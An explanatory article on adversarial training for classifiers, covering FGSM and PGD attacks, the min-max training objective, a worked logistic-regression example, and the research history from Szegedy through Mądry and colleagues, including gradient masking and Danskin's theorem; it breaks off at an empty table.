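# Adversarial training: how training on perturbed data makes classifiers robust, and its use in scientific data analysis

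## What adversarial training is and how it works

Adversarial training is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, so that small changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. During training, an algorithm shifts each input slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The classifier then learns from the shifted input, paired with the original correct label. As the classifier changes, the algorithm computes new shifts that most increase the error of the current version.

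The method grew out of image recognition, where researchers had found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate network misclassify a picture. An attacker could exploit this weakness to get past a malware filter or a face-recognition gate. Physicists later adopted the same algorithm for a problem that involves no attacker. They train classifiers on simulated particle collisions and then apply them to recorded ones, and the small changes represent errors in the simulation.

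NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among three kinds of defence that have proved resilient to attack. The others are randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over random noise, and formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of the classifier's output. NIST also notes that adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unmodified inputs and takes far more computing than standard training.

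### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes in a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features. For a photograph, these are the pixel brightness values; for a spray of particles in a collider, they might be momenta and angles. The classifier uses the features to compute a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The computation depends on adjustable numbers called weights, denoted collectively by θ. A large neural network has millions of weights or more.

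Training measures error with a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the prediction for an input x with true class y gets worse. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Ordinary training on unperturbed data, called nominal training, uses gradient descent to lower the average loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The algorithm computes these slopes on a small random batch of examples, moves each weight a short way against its slope, and repeats with another batch. A setting called the learning rate scales the size of each step.

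Unlike training, an attack holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which has one slope per feature. If the slope for a pixel is positive, brightening that pixel increases the loss. Backpropagation, the routine that computes the gradient for the weights, can also compute this gradient with about the same amount of computation.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

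An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. Write the change as δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest δ that the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on how one measures size. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

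The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, every feature can change by up to 0.2 at the same time, so the allowed region is a box around x. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. With an L2 budget of 0.2, a larger change to one feature leaves less room for changes to the others, and the allowed region is a ball around x. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable. For example, shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 of the brightness range is a change of only 0.03 in L∞ but 1.74 in L2.

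Neither norm captures what a person would call a similar image, as Zhao notes in the deep-learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but both make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible. Often x + δ must also remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues require in their survey *Adversarial Training* (2024).

The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that a threat model is necessary even when robustness is studied for reasons other than security. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivial to disprove. In *Towards Deep Learning Models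 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that a budget is too large if it lets an attacker change every pixel by more than half the brightness range, because the attacker can then turn any picture uniform grey and no classifier can recover the label.

Attacks are usually sorted into three levels by how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the predictions. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Even a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the real target.

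Researchers usually test robustness against attackers with full (white-box) access to the model, although few real attackers have it. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), they do this because full access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement of a defence.

Researchers report two figures for a trained classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, which may be a standard suite such as AutoAttack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack searches for adversarial examples near each input and can miss some that exist.

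### Computing a perturbation: FGSM and PGD

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In this formula, x is the original input, y is its true class, θ is the weights (which stay fixed), ε is the L∞ budget and x′ is the perturbed input. The sign function replaces each slope in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every feature with a nonzero slope moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

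Discarding the steepness looks wasteful, but under an L∞ budget it is the right thing to do. Close to x, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the input:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_d\delta_d$$

where g₁, …, g_d are the entries of the gradient. Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The loss then rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Under an L2 budget the features compete for one allowance, and steepness matters again: the best step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), an early survey, lists this version as the fast gradient L2 method.

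The straight-line approximation gets worse as the input moves further from x, and for a neural network the slopes can change sign well before the edge of the box. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as an attack built to be fast rather than optimal, and adds that several smaller steps, clipped to the same total budget, give better results. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, works in this way:

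$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Now x_t is the perturbed input after t steps and α is the size of one step, usually smaller than ε. PGD computes the gradient afresh at each x_t, so it can turn when the slopes change. The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region by the nearest point inside. For an L∞ box this amounts to clipping: if a feature has drifted more than ε from its original value, projection sets it back to exactly ε away. The starting point x₀ is usually a random point in the box. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

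For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, taking seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps could move a pixel by 14 levels, so projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

### The training objective and the loop

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over weights of an expected maximum over perturbations:

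$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause for one example and one setting of the weights. E averages this worst-case loss over examples (x, y) from the data distribution D, or in practice over the training set. The outer minimization finds the weights that make this average as small as possible. When ε is zero, the only allowed perturbation is δ = 0, and the formula reduces to nominal training.

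Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the perturbation is chosen after the weights are fixed. Good weights must therefore do well against perturbations tailored to them, which is how the formula expresses the white-box assumption. If the average worst-case loss were close to zero, almost no example from D would have an allowed perturbation that changes its predicted class, but perturbations outside the budget might still change it.

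No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training substitutes the output of an attack. The standard loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled examples from the training set.
2. Freeze the weights. For each example, pick a random starting point within the budget and run a fixed number of PGD steps to raise the loss.
3. Give each perturbed input the label of the original. An altered photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat".
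4. Compute the average loss on the perturbed batch and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a short step against that gradient.
6. Throw the perturbed inputs away and return to the first step.

Adversarial training differs from simply adding a fixed set of adversarial examples to a dataset because it generates new examples against the current weights as training proceeds. A perturbation that causes a misclassification at one point in training may no longer do so after a thousand updates, and by then the model may have become vulnerable to different perturbations.

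The fourth step differentiates the loss as if the perturbation were a constant, even though the attack used the weights to find it. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss varies smoothly with the weights and the attack has found a true maximum. The gradient of the loss at that maximum then gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Real networks meet neither condition, because many of their units have a kink where the output switches from zero to a rising line, and PGD finds local maxima that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and that for a local maximum the theorem still applies to a smaller region around it. They also cite their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

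Seven PGD steps need seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in nominal training. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) still rank adversarial training among the most effective defences, but aim to reduce the computation it needs. They perturb only the 20 to 30 per cent of each batch around which the classifier's output seems least stable, train on the remaining examples unchanged, and report robust accuracy that matches or exceeds that of the other methods they tested. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed clean and perturbed inputs when the method was first developed, minimising a loss that gave equal weight to each original and its FGSM version.

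### A worked example

Logistic regression is simple enough to work through one round of the loop by hand. With three features and no constant term, the model computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and predicts class +1 if s is positive and −1 if it is negative. The probability it assigns to class +1 is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and for an example whose true class is +1, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Take weights w = (2, −3, 1), an input x = (1, 0.5, 0.2) whose true class is +1, and an L∞ budget of ε = 0.2. On the clean input the score is

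$$s = 2(1) - 3(0.5) + 1(0.2) = 0.7$$

which is positive, so the prediction is correct. The probability of class +1 is 0.668 and the loss is 0.403.

To attack, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For logistic regression it equals −(1 − σ(s))w, which here is −0.332 × (2, −3, 1) = (−0.664, 0.995, −0.332). The signs are (−1, +1, −1), so FGSM lowers the first feature by 0.2, raises the second by 0.2 and lowers the third by 0.2:

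$$x' = (0.8,\; 0.7,\; 0) \qquad s' = 2(0.8) - 3(0.7) + 1(0) = -0.5$$

The score is now negative, so the prediction is wrong. The probability of class +1 has dropped to 0.378 and the loss has risen to 0.974. The score fell by 1.2, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × (2 + 3 + 1).

No other point in the box gives a lower score. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression because the score is a linear function of the input. PGD would not improve on it here. Starting from x with steps of 0.05, PGD would reach the same corner after four steps, and projection would undo every step after that. The smallest L∞ budget that lowers a score of 0.7 to zero is 0.7/6, or about 0.117. For L2, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, √14, and the threshold is about 0.187.

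Next comes the weight update, computed on the perturbed input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − σ(s′))x′, or −0.622 × (0.8, 0.7, 0) = (−0.498, −0.436, 0). With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = (2,\,-3,\,1) + 0.5\,(0.498,\; 0.436,\; 0) = (2.249,\; -2.782,\; 1)$$

The signs of the weights have not changed, so x′ is still the worst point in the box. Its score is now 2.249 × 0.8 − 2.782 × 0.7 + 1 × 0, or about −0.15. The classifier still gets x′ wrong, but less confidently, and the worst-case loss has fallen from 0.974 to 0.770. A second update of the same kind raises the worst-case score to about 0.16, and from then on the classifier gets every point in the box right.

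The table sets these updates beside ordinary ones, which use the clean input x and the same learning rate.

| Weights after | Score on clean input | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| One adversarial update | 1.06 | −0.15 |
| Two adversarial updates | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| One ordinary update | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Two ordinary updates | 1.10 | −0.14 |

Ordinary training also improves the worst case here, but more slowly, mostly because its steps are shorter. The loss is higher at x′ than at x, so the adversarial update is scaled by 0.62 and the ordinary update by 0.33. The difference in direction matters less. The attack has pushed the third feature to zero, so the adversarial update doesn't change the third weight, whereas the ordinary update enlarges it and therefore the sum that the attacker multiplies by ε. With only one example to fit, no other example conflicts with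 a robust solution, but a real training set contains thousands of examples that pull the weights in different directions.

We can also check Danskin's theorem on this example. For class +1, the worst-case loss is exactly ln(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) − s)), where s is the clean score. Its gradient with respect to the weights is −(1 − σ(s′))(x − ε sign(w)). Since x − ε sign(w) = x′, this matches the gradient found earlier by treating the perturbation as a constant.

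### Noise augmentation and other "adversarial" methods

Random noise is easier to compute than an adversarial perturbation, but it usually changes the score less because its direction is random. In the example above, noise that shifts each feature by +0.2 or −0.2 at random has eight possible sign patterns, and only two of them make the score negative. The average change in the score is zero. The gap between random and worst-case perturbations widens with the number of features. If n weights have equal size, the worst-case perturbation moves a linear score √n times as far as random signs typically do. For an image of 784 pixels, that is a factor of 28.

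Goodfellow and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget ε of 0.25. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error was 86.2% after training with random shifts of ±ε and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. The comparison clearly shows that noise is no substitute for adversarial training, but the 17.9% is not strong evidence of robustness to stronger attacks, because FGSM also generated the training perturbations.

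Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, share the word and the min-max form but have a different purpose. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into synthetic data, such as images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a given item is real. Training solves

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

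where x ranges over real data. With unlimited data and networks of unlimited capacity, Zhao shows, the best generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. The product of the exercise is the generator. In adversarial training the product is a classifier, and its opponent is usually a search procedure such as PGD, with no weights of its own to learn, which can only make small changes to existing inputs.

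Domain-adversarial training is easily confused with adversarial training, above all in physics, where both address the gap between simulation and measurement. In domain-adversarial training, the classifier converts each input into an internal representation, and a second network learns to identify from that representation which of two datasets the input came from, for instance simulated or recorded collisions. Training adjusts the representation so that the class remains easy to predict but the second network does no better than chance. This requires samples from both datasets but labels for only one, and it can remove only differences that appear in those samples. Adversarial training requires a single labelled dataset and a choice of ε, the maximum perturbation size. It prepares the classifier for the most harmful shift within that limit, whether or not real data ever shift that way.

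## The original arguments and the first experiments

Adversarial training began as a way to make networks more accurate on ordinary data and gradually became a defence against attack between 2013 and 2018. In those years, researchers gave two different reasons why it should work. One was based on the claim that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. The other came from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that still work under the worst allowed error in the data.

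### The nearest misclassified image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. Given an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they wanted the shortest perturbation r for which x + r is still a valid image and the network assigns it to l. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they minimised

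$$c\,\|r\| + L(\theta, x+r, l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The loss is measured against the wrong label l, so lowering it moves the prediction towards l, while the constant c sets the penalty on long perturbations. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, for the minimisation and searched over values of c for a short perturbation that still produced the label l.

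The search succeeded for every image tested, on networks ranging from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, a large classifier of photographs. On MNIST, changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The same altered images often fooled other networks too. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for one network gave the other an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. The effect was modest, probably because a minimal perturbation only just crosses the decision boundary of the network it was made for. When they scaled the perturbations up to size 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The weakness therefore could not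 be specific to one network or one training set.

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They bounded how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a change in its input, and the eight bounds multiply to about 790,000. A bound this large allows instability but does not prove it, whereas a small bound would have ruled it out. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number.

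The same paper describes the first retraining on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They reported the result as better accuracy on clean images and gave no figure for the retrained network's resistance to attack. Each example needed its own L-BFGS search, so the procedure was too slow for larger experiments.

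### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had both worked on the 2013 paper, abandoned its tentative explanation a year later. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear and have many inputs, so small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output.

Take a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average absolute size m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

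$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon m n$$

No single input has moved by more than ε, but the total shift grows in proportion to n. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a digit of 784 pixels gives a shift of 0.39, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, gives a shift of 75. This assumes that m stays the same as n grows. If the average weight shrank like 1/√n, the shift would grow only like √n, and if it shrank like 1/n, the shift would stay constant.

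Goodfellow and colleagues gave another reason to regard this as a fault. An 8-bit image discards brightness differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. A linear classifier cannot, because it adds up their effects across all the pixels.

For a linear model this is simple algebra and still holds, but for deep networks it was a hypothesis. Two observations supported it. Designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, and FGSM worked well even though it treats the loss as linear. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised a linear softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image along the FGSM direction and found one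 long stretch of wrong answers, rather than the scattered pockets that the rational-number picture predicted.

The linearity argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, a perturbation that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a deep network to a softmax classifier and to a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only near stored points. When the deep network and the second model were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial network did so 54.3% of the time. The difference fits the hypothesis, but even the radial network's agreement was far above the one in nine expected by chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues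 acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* records that most researchers then thought of deep networks as highly non-linear, and that the contrary idea became known as the linearity hypothesis. The hypothesis has held up only in part. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the regions along the path from an image to its FGSM version. The two ends lay in different regions, though they would share one if the hypothesis were literally true, and the networks were less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that the slope at the original image is often a good enough guide for one step to cause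 an error. Rival explanations have since appeared, including the one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM needs only a single gradient computation, so it made adversarial training computationally practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that weighted clean and FGSM examples equally. They regarded it mainly as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set.

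Their MNIST network had an error rate of 0.94% on clean test images, and FGSM training reduced it to 0.84%. On the 10,000 test images, that is ten fewer errors, about the size of the sampling error. They then widened each layer from 240 to 1,600 units. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%, but it averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training and a new rule for when to stop training. This difference is better evidence of regularisation than the first result, although the new stopping rule may have contributed to it.

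They also compared the method with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the summed absolute weights to the loss. The two are similar in logistic regression, where an attacker subtracts ε times the same sum from the score. But unlike the weight-decay penalty, the adversarial penalty fades once the classifier is confident, because the loss curve flattens out there. In practice, adversarial training worked with ε = 0.25, while a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left training error above 5%.

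In the same experiments, adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network, so an attacker who knew nothing of the defended network's weights did slightly better than one who had them.

### ImageNet and label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended the method from digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an Inception v3 network on 50 machines and perturbed half of each batch of 32 images. They drew a new ε for each perturbed image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 brightness scale, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value.

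"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" favoured a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points.

They arrived at that variant because a network trained and tested on ordinary FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, 87.0% against 76.6% at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step leaves a simple, regular pattern from which the network can learn to read the label. The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the true label. They also checked the 2014 MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to have changed the earlier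 conclusions. Because of label leaking, they advised against measuring robustness with FGSM on the true label, and no later work has undermined that advice.

Even without the leak, the adversarially trained network was not robust. An iterative version of the least-likely-class attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 16, barely above the 0.7% of an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this did not help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

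They measured how often adversarial examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a copy trained from a different random start. The rate was 56 to 58% for FGSM and 13 to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Since the damaging attacks seemed to transfer poorly and the network resisted the ones that transferred well, they inferred that it had some protection against black-box attackers.

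### How one-step training hides the gradient

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this inference was wrong. One-step training minimises the loss at the point that FGSM finds. A flexible network can lower that loss by becoming robust, so that no nearby point has a high loss, but it can also do so by bending its loss surface close to each training image so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. FGSM then returns a harmless perturbation, and the training loss is just as low even though harmful perturbations still exist. Tramèr and colleagues compare this with reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

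The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, and they found it in Kurakin's own network. They measured the loss from the one-step attack as a share of the loss from an iterative attack. The share was 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. (Even the 19% fits poorly with the linearity argument, since a truly linear loss would give 100%.) The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's, 0.17 against 0.10, so the gradient was misleading but had not vanished.

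Two attacks that needed little computation exposed the problem. With the least-likely-class step at ε = 16, the white-box error rate was 26.6%, but the same step computed on a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. The 19.6% on MNIST had been an early hint of this pattern. The second attack moved each pixel up or down at random by half the budget before taking the gradient, to leave the distorted neighbourhood of the image. The white-box error rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps achieved only 58.3%, so for this network a random first step helped an attacker more than a first step along the gradient.

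Their remedy, ensemble training, was to take some of the perturbations from other networks that were already trained and held fixed. The network in training cannot weaken these attacks because they do not depend on its weights. The worst error over a set of black-box attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger network, while clean accuracy fell slightly. The larger network finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which entrants had to attack it without seeing it. Ensemble training gave almost no improvement against white-box attackers who used several steps or the random start. Mądry and colleagues dismissed it for white-box attacks because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

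The diagnosis has lasted better than the remedy. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with full access, at ε = 8:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which is the characteristic sign of label leaking, and PGD made it misclassify every test image. Yet its accuracy was 95.0% under an FGSM attack with a small random start, like the one that had revealed masking in Kurakin's network. A test that takes little compute can thus detect masking in one network but miss it entirely in another.

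Researchers now call the sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through one-step training, robustness to PGD collapses to about zero. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), Wong and colleagues found in 2020 that a random starting point and a slightly longer step prevent the collapse at moderate ε, and a 2022 method called N-FGSM extended this to larger ε. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that existing remedies did not adequately account for the mechanism. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift that does not show up in the training loss.

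### The argument from robust optimisation

Researchers outside deep learning had studied robust optimisation for decades. An engineer minimising an objective function often has imprecise data, and the solution that is best for the measured values may be very poor for slightly different ones. In robust optimisation, the engineer specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the data might truly have, and chooses the solution with the lowest worst-case objective over that set.

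Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied this to network training, with a small box or ball around each training example as the uncertainty set, which gives the min-max objective. Its inner maximum is intractable, so they replaced it with one step on a linear approximation of the loss. With a box, that step is FGSM, which makes the 2014 method a special case of theirs. A ball in the L1 norm, which limits the total size of the changes, gives an attack that alters only the pixel where the loss has the steepest slope. Changing that one pixel was sometimes enough to make a network misclassify a digit.

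Their tests were weak. They built 1,203 altered MNIST digits that fooled a baseline network, and a network trained with the box classified 80% of them correctly. They also attacked the new network directly, but only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the reported accuracy was 70% at ε = 0.7, a budget that lets an attacker turn every image uniform grey. Such high accuracy at that budget suggests that the attack was weak, rather than that the network was robust.

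Mądry and colleagues kept the objective but presented adversarial training as a route to a general guarantee, because a near-zero worst-case loss rules out every allowed attack. Earlier work had defended against particular known attacks. However, PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low loss under PGD implies robustness only if PGD comes close to the true maximum.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested projected gradient descent (PGD) on five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, PGD started from 100,000 random points in the allowed box and ran until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The paper conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses than PGD,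 so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

The experiment supports that conjecture without proving it. Agreement among restarts shows that the search gives consistent results, but it could consistently miss an isolated peak, as they acknowledged. It could also fail from every start if a network masked its gradients widely enough. Restarts made some difference even in their own tests, where going from one start to 20 lowered robust accuracy on MNIST from 93.2% to 90.4%.

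### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify the outer minimisation. They discussed two ways in which real networks don't match the theorem's assumptions. The loss has kinks, and the inner maximisation may reach only a local maximum. A third problem went unnoticed for several years.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss at one example. The theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

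$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. From this result, Mądry and colleagues derived the corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of these perturbations lowers the worst-case loss φ. Their proof shows that a step along the gradient raises φ and infers that the opposite step lowers it. That inference is valid when only one perturbation attains the maximum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample to the general statement, in which φ rises however small the learning rate.

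Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). A short step of −t(3, 1) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 10t but raises it at the second by 2t, so the worst-case loss increases. A step of (0, −t) would have lowered both losses by t, but finding it requires both gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the right direction depends on all the perturbations that maximise the loss.

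Exact ties are presumably rare in a trained network, but near-ties are enough to cause trouble when the steps have a finite length. The restart experiment produced a great many distinct maxima with almost equal losses. This result makes the outer step less secure, even though it also makes the inner problem look manageable.

Inexact attacks are a further source of error. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can mislead when the attack falls well short of the maximum, and *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* reports experiments in which alternating between attack and update does not converge. Practitioners still use the method. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), the theorem does not strictly apply, but training seems to give good robustness to the kind of perturbation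 it used. The observed fall in adversarial loss supports the outer step, while the theorem motivates it.

### Capacity and the first robust networks

A network may also be too small to be robust. A robust boundary must separate the boxes around the points, not just the points themselves, which can require a much more intricate shape. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. With nominal training, even the small networks reached good accuracy. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, while larger ones reached steadily lower adversarial loss.

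On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8% and clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%. The extra capacity mostly recovered clean accuracy and added little robustness. Kurakin and colleagues had likewise found that larger adversarially trained networks resisted one-step attacks better, though the trend was less regular for iterative attacks.

The main results came from larger networks trained on PGD examples. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the strongest white-box attack tested left accuracy at 89.3%, whereas FGSM alone had reduced the accuracy of a network trained without adversarial examples to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, the strongest white-box attack left accuracy at 45.8% (see the table above), which Mądry and colleagues called significant but far from satisfactory.

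The MNIST figure is the more impressive of the two but less informative, because over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly black or white. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a network that had no adversarial training. With ε at most 0.3, an attacker can then flip only the 6% of pixels in the middle of the range. The network's error under an iterative white-box attack was at most 11.4%, about the same as Mądry's. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack lowered both networks' accuracy to 65%.

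Mądry's network learned a similar trick through training. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each just scaled the image and cut off dark pixels below a threshold. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, PGD made it misclassify every test image, so the filters alone did not explain the trained network's robustness. Still, no comparably simple clean-up is known for photographs, and success on MNIST was a poor predictor of success on them.

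These experiments also changed the conclusion about regularisation. The table lists clean accuracy under nominal and adversarial training for each of the early papers.

| Study | Dataset | Training attack | Nominal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
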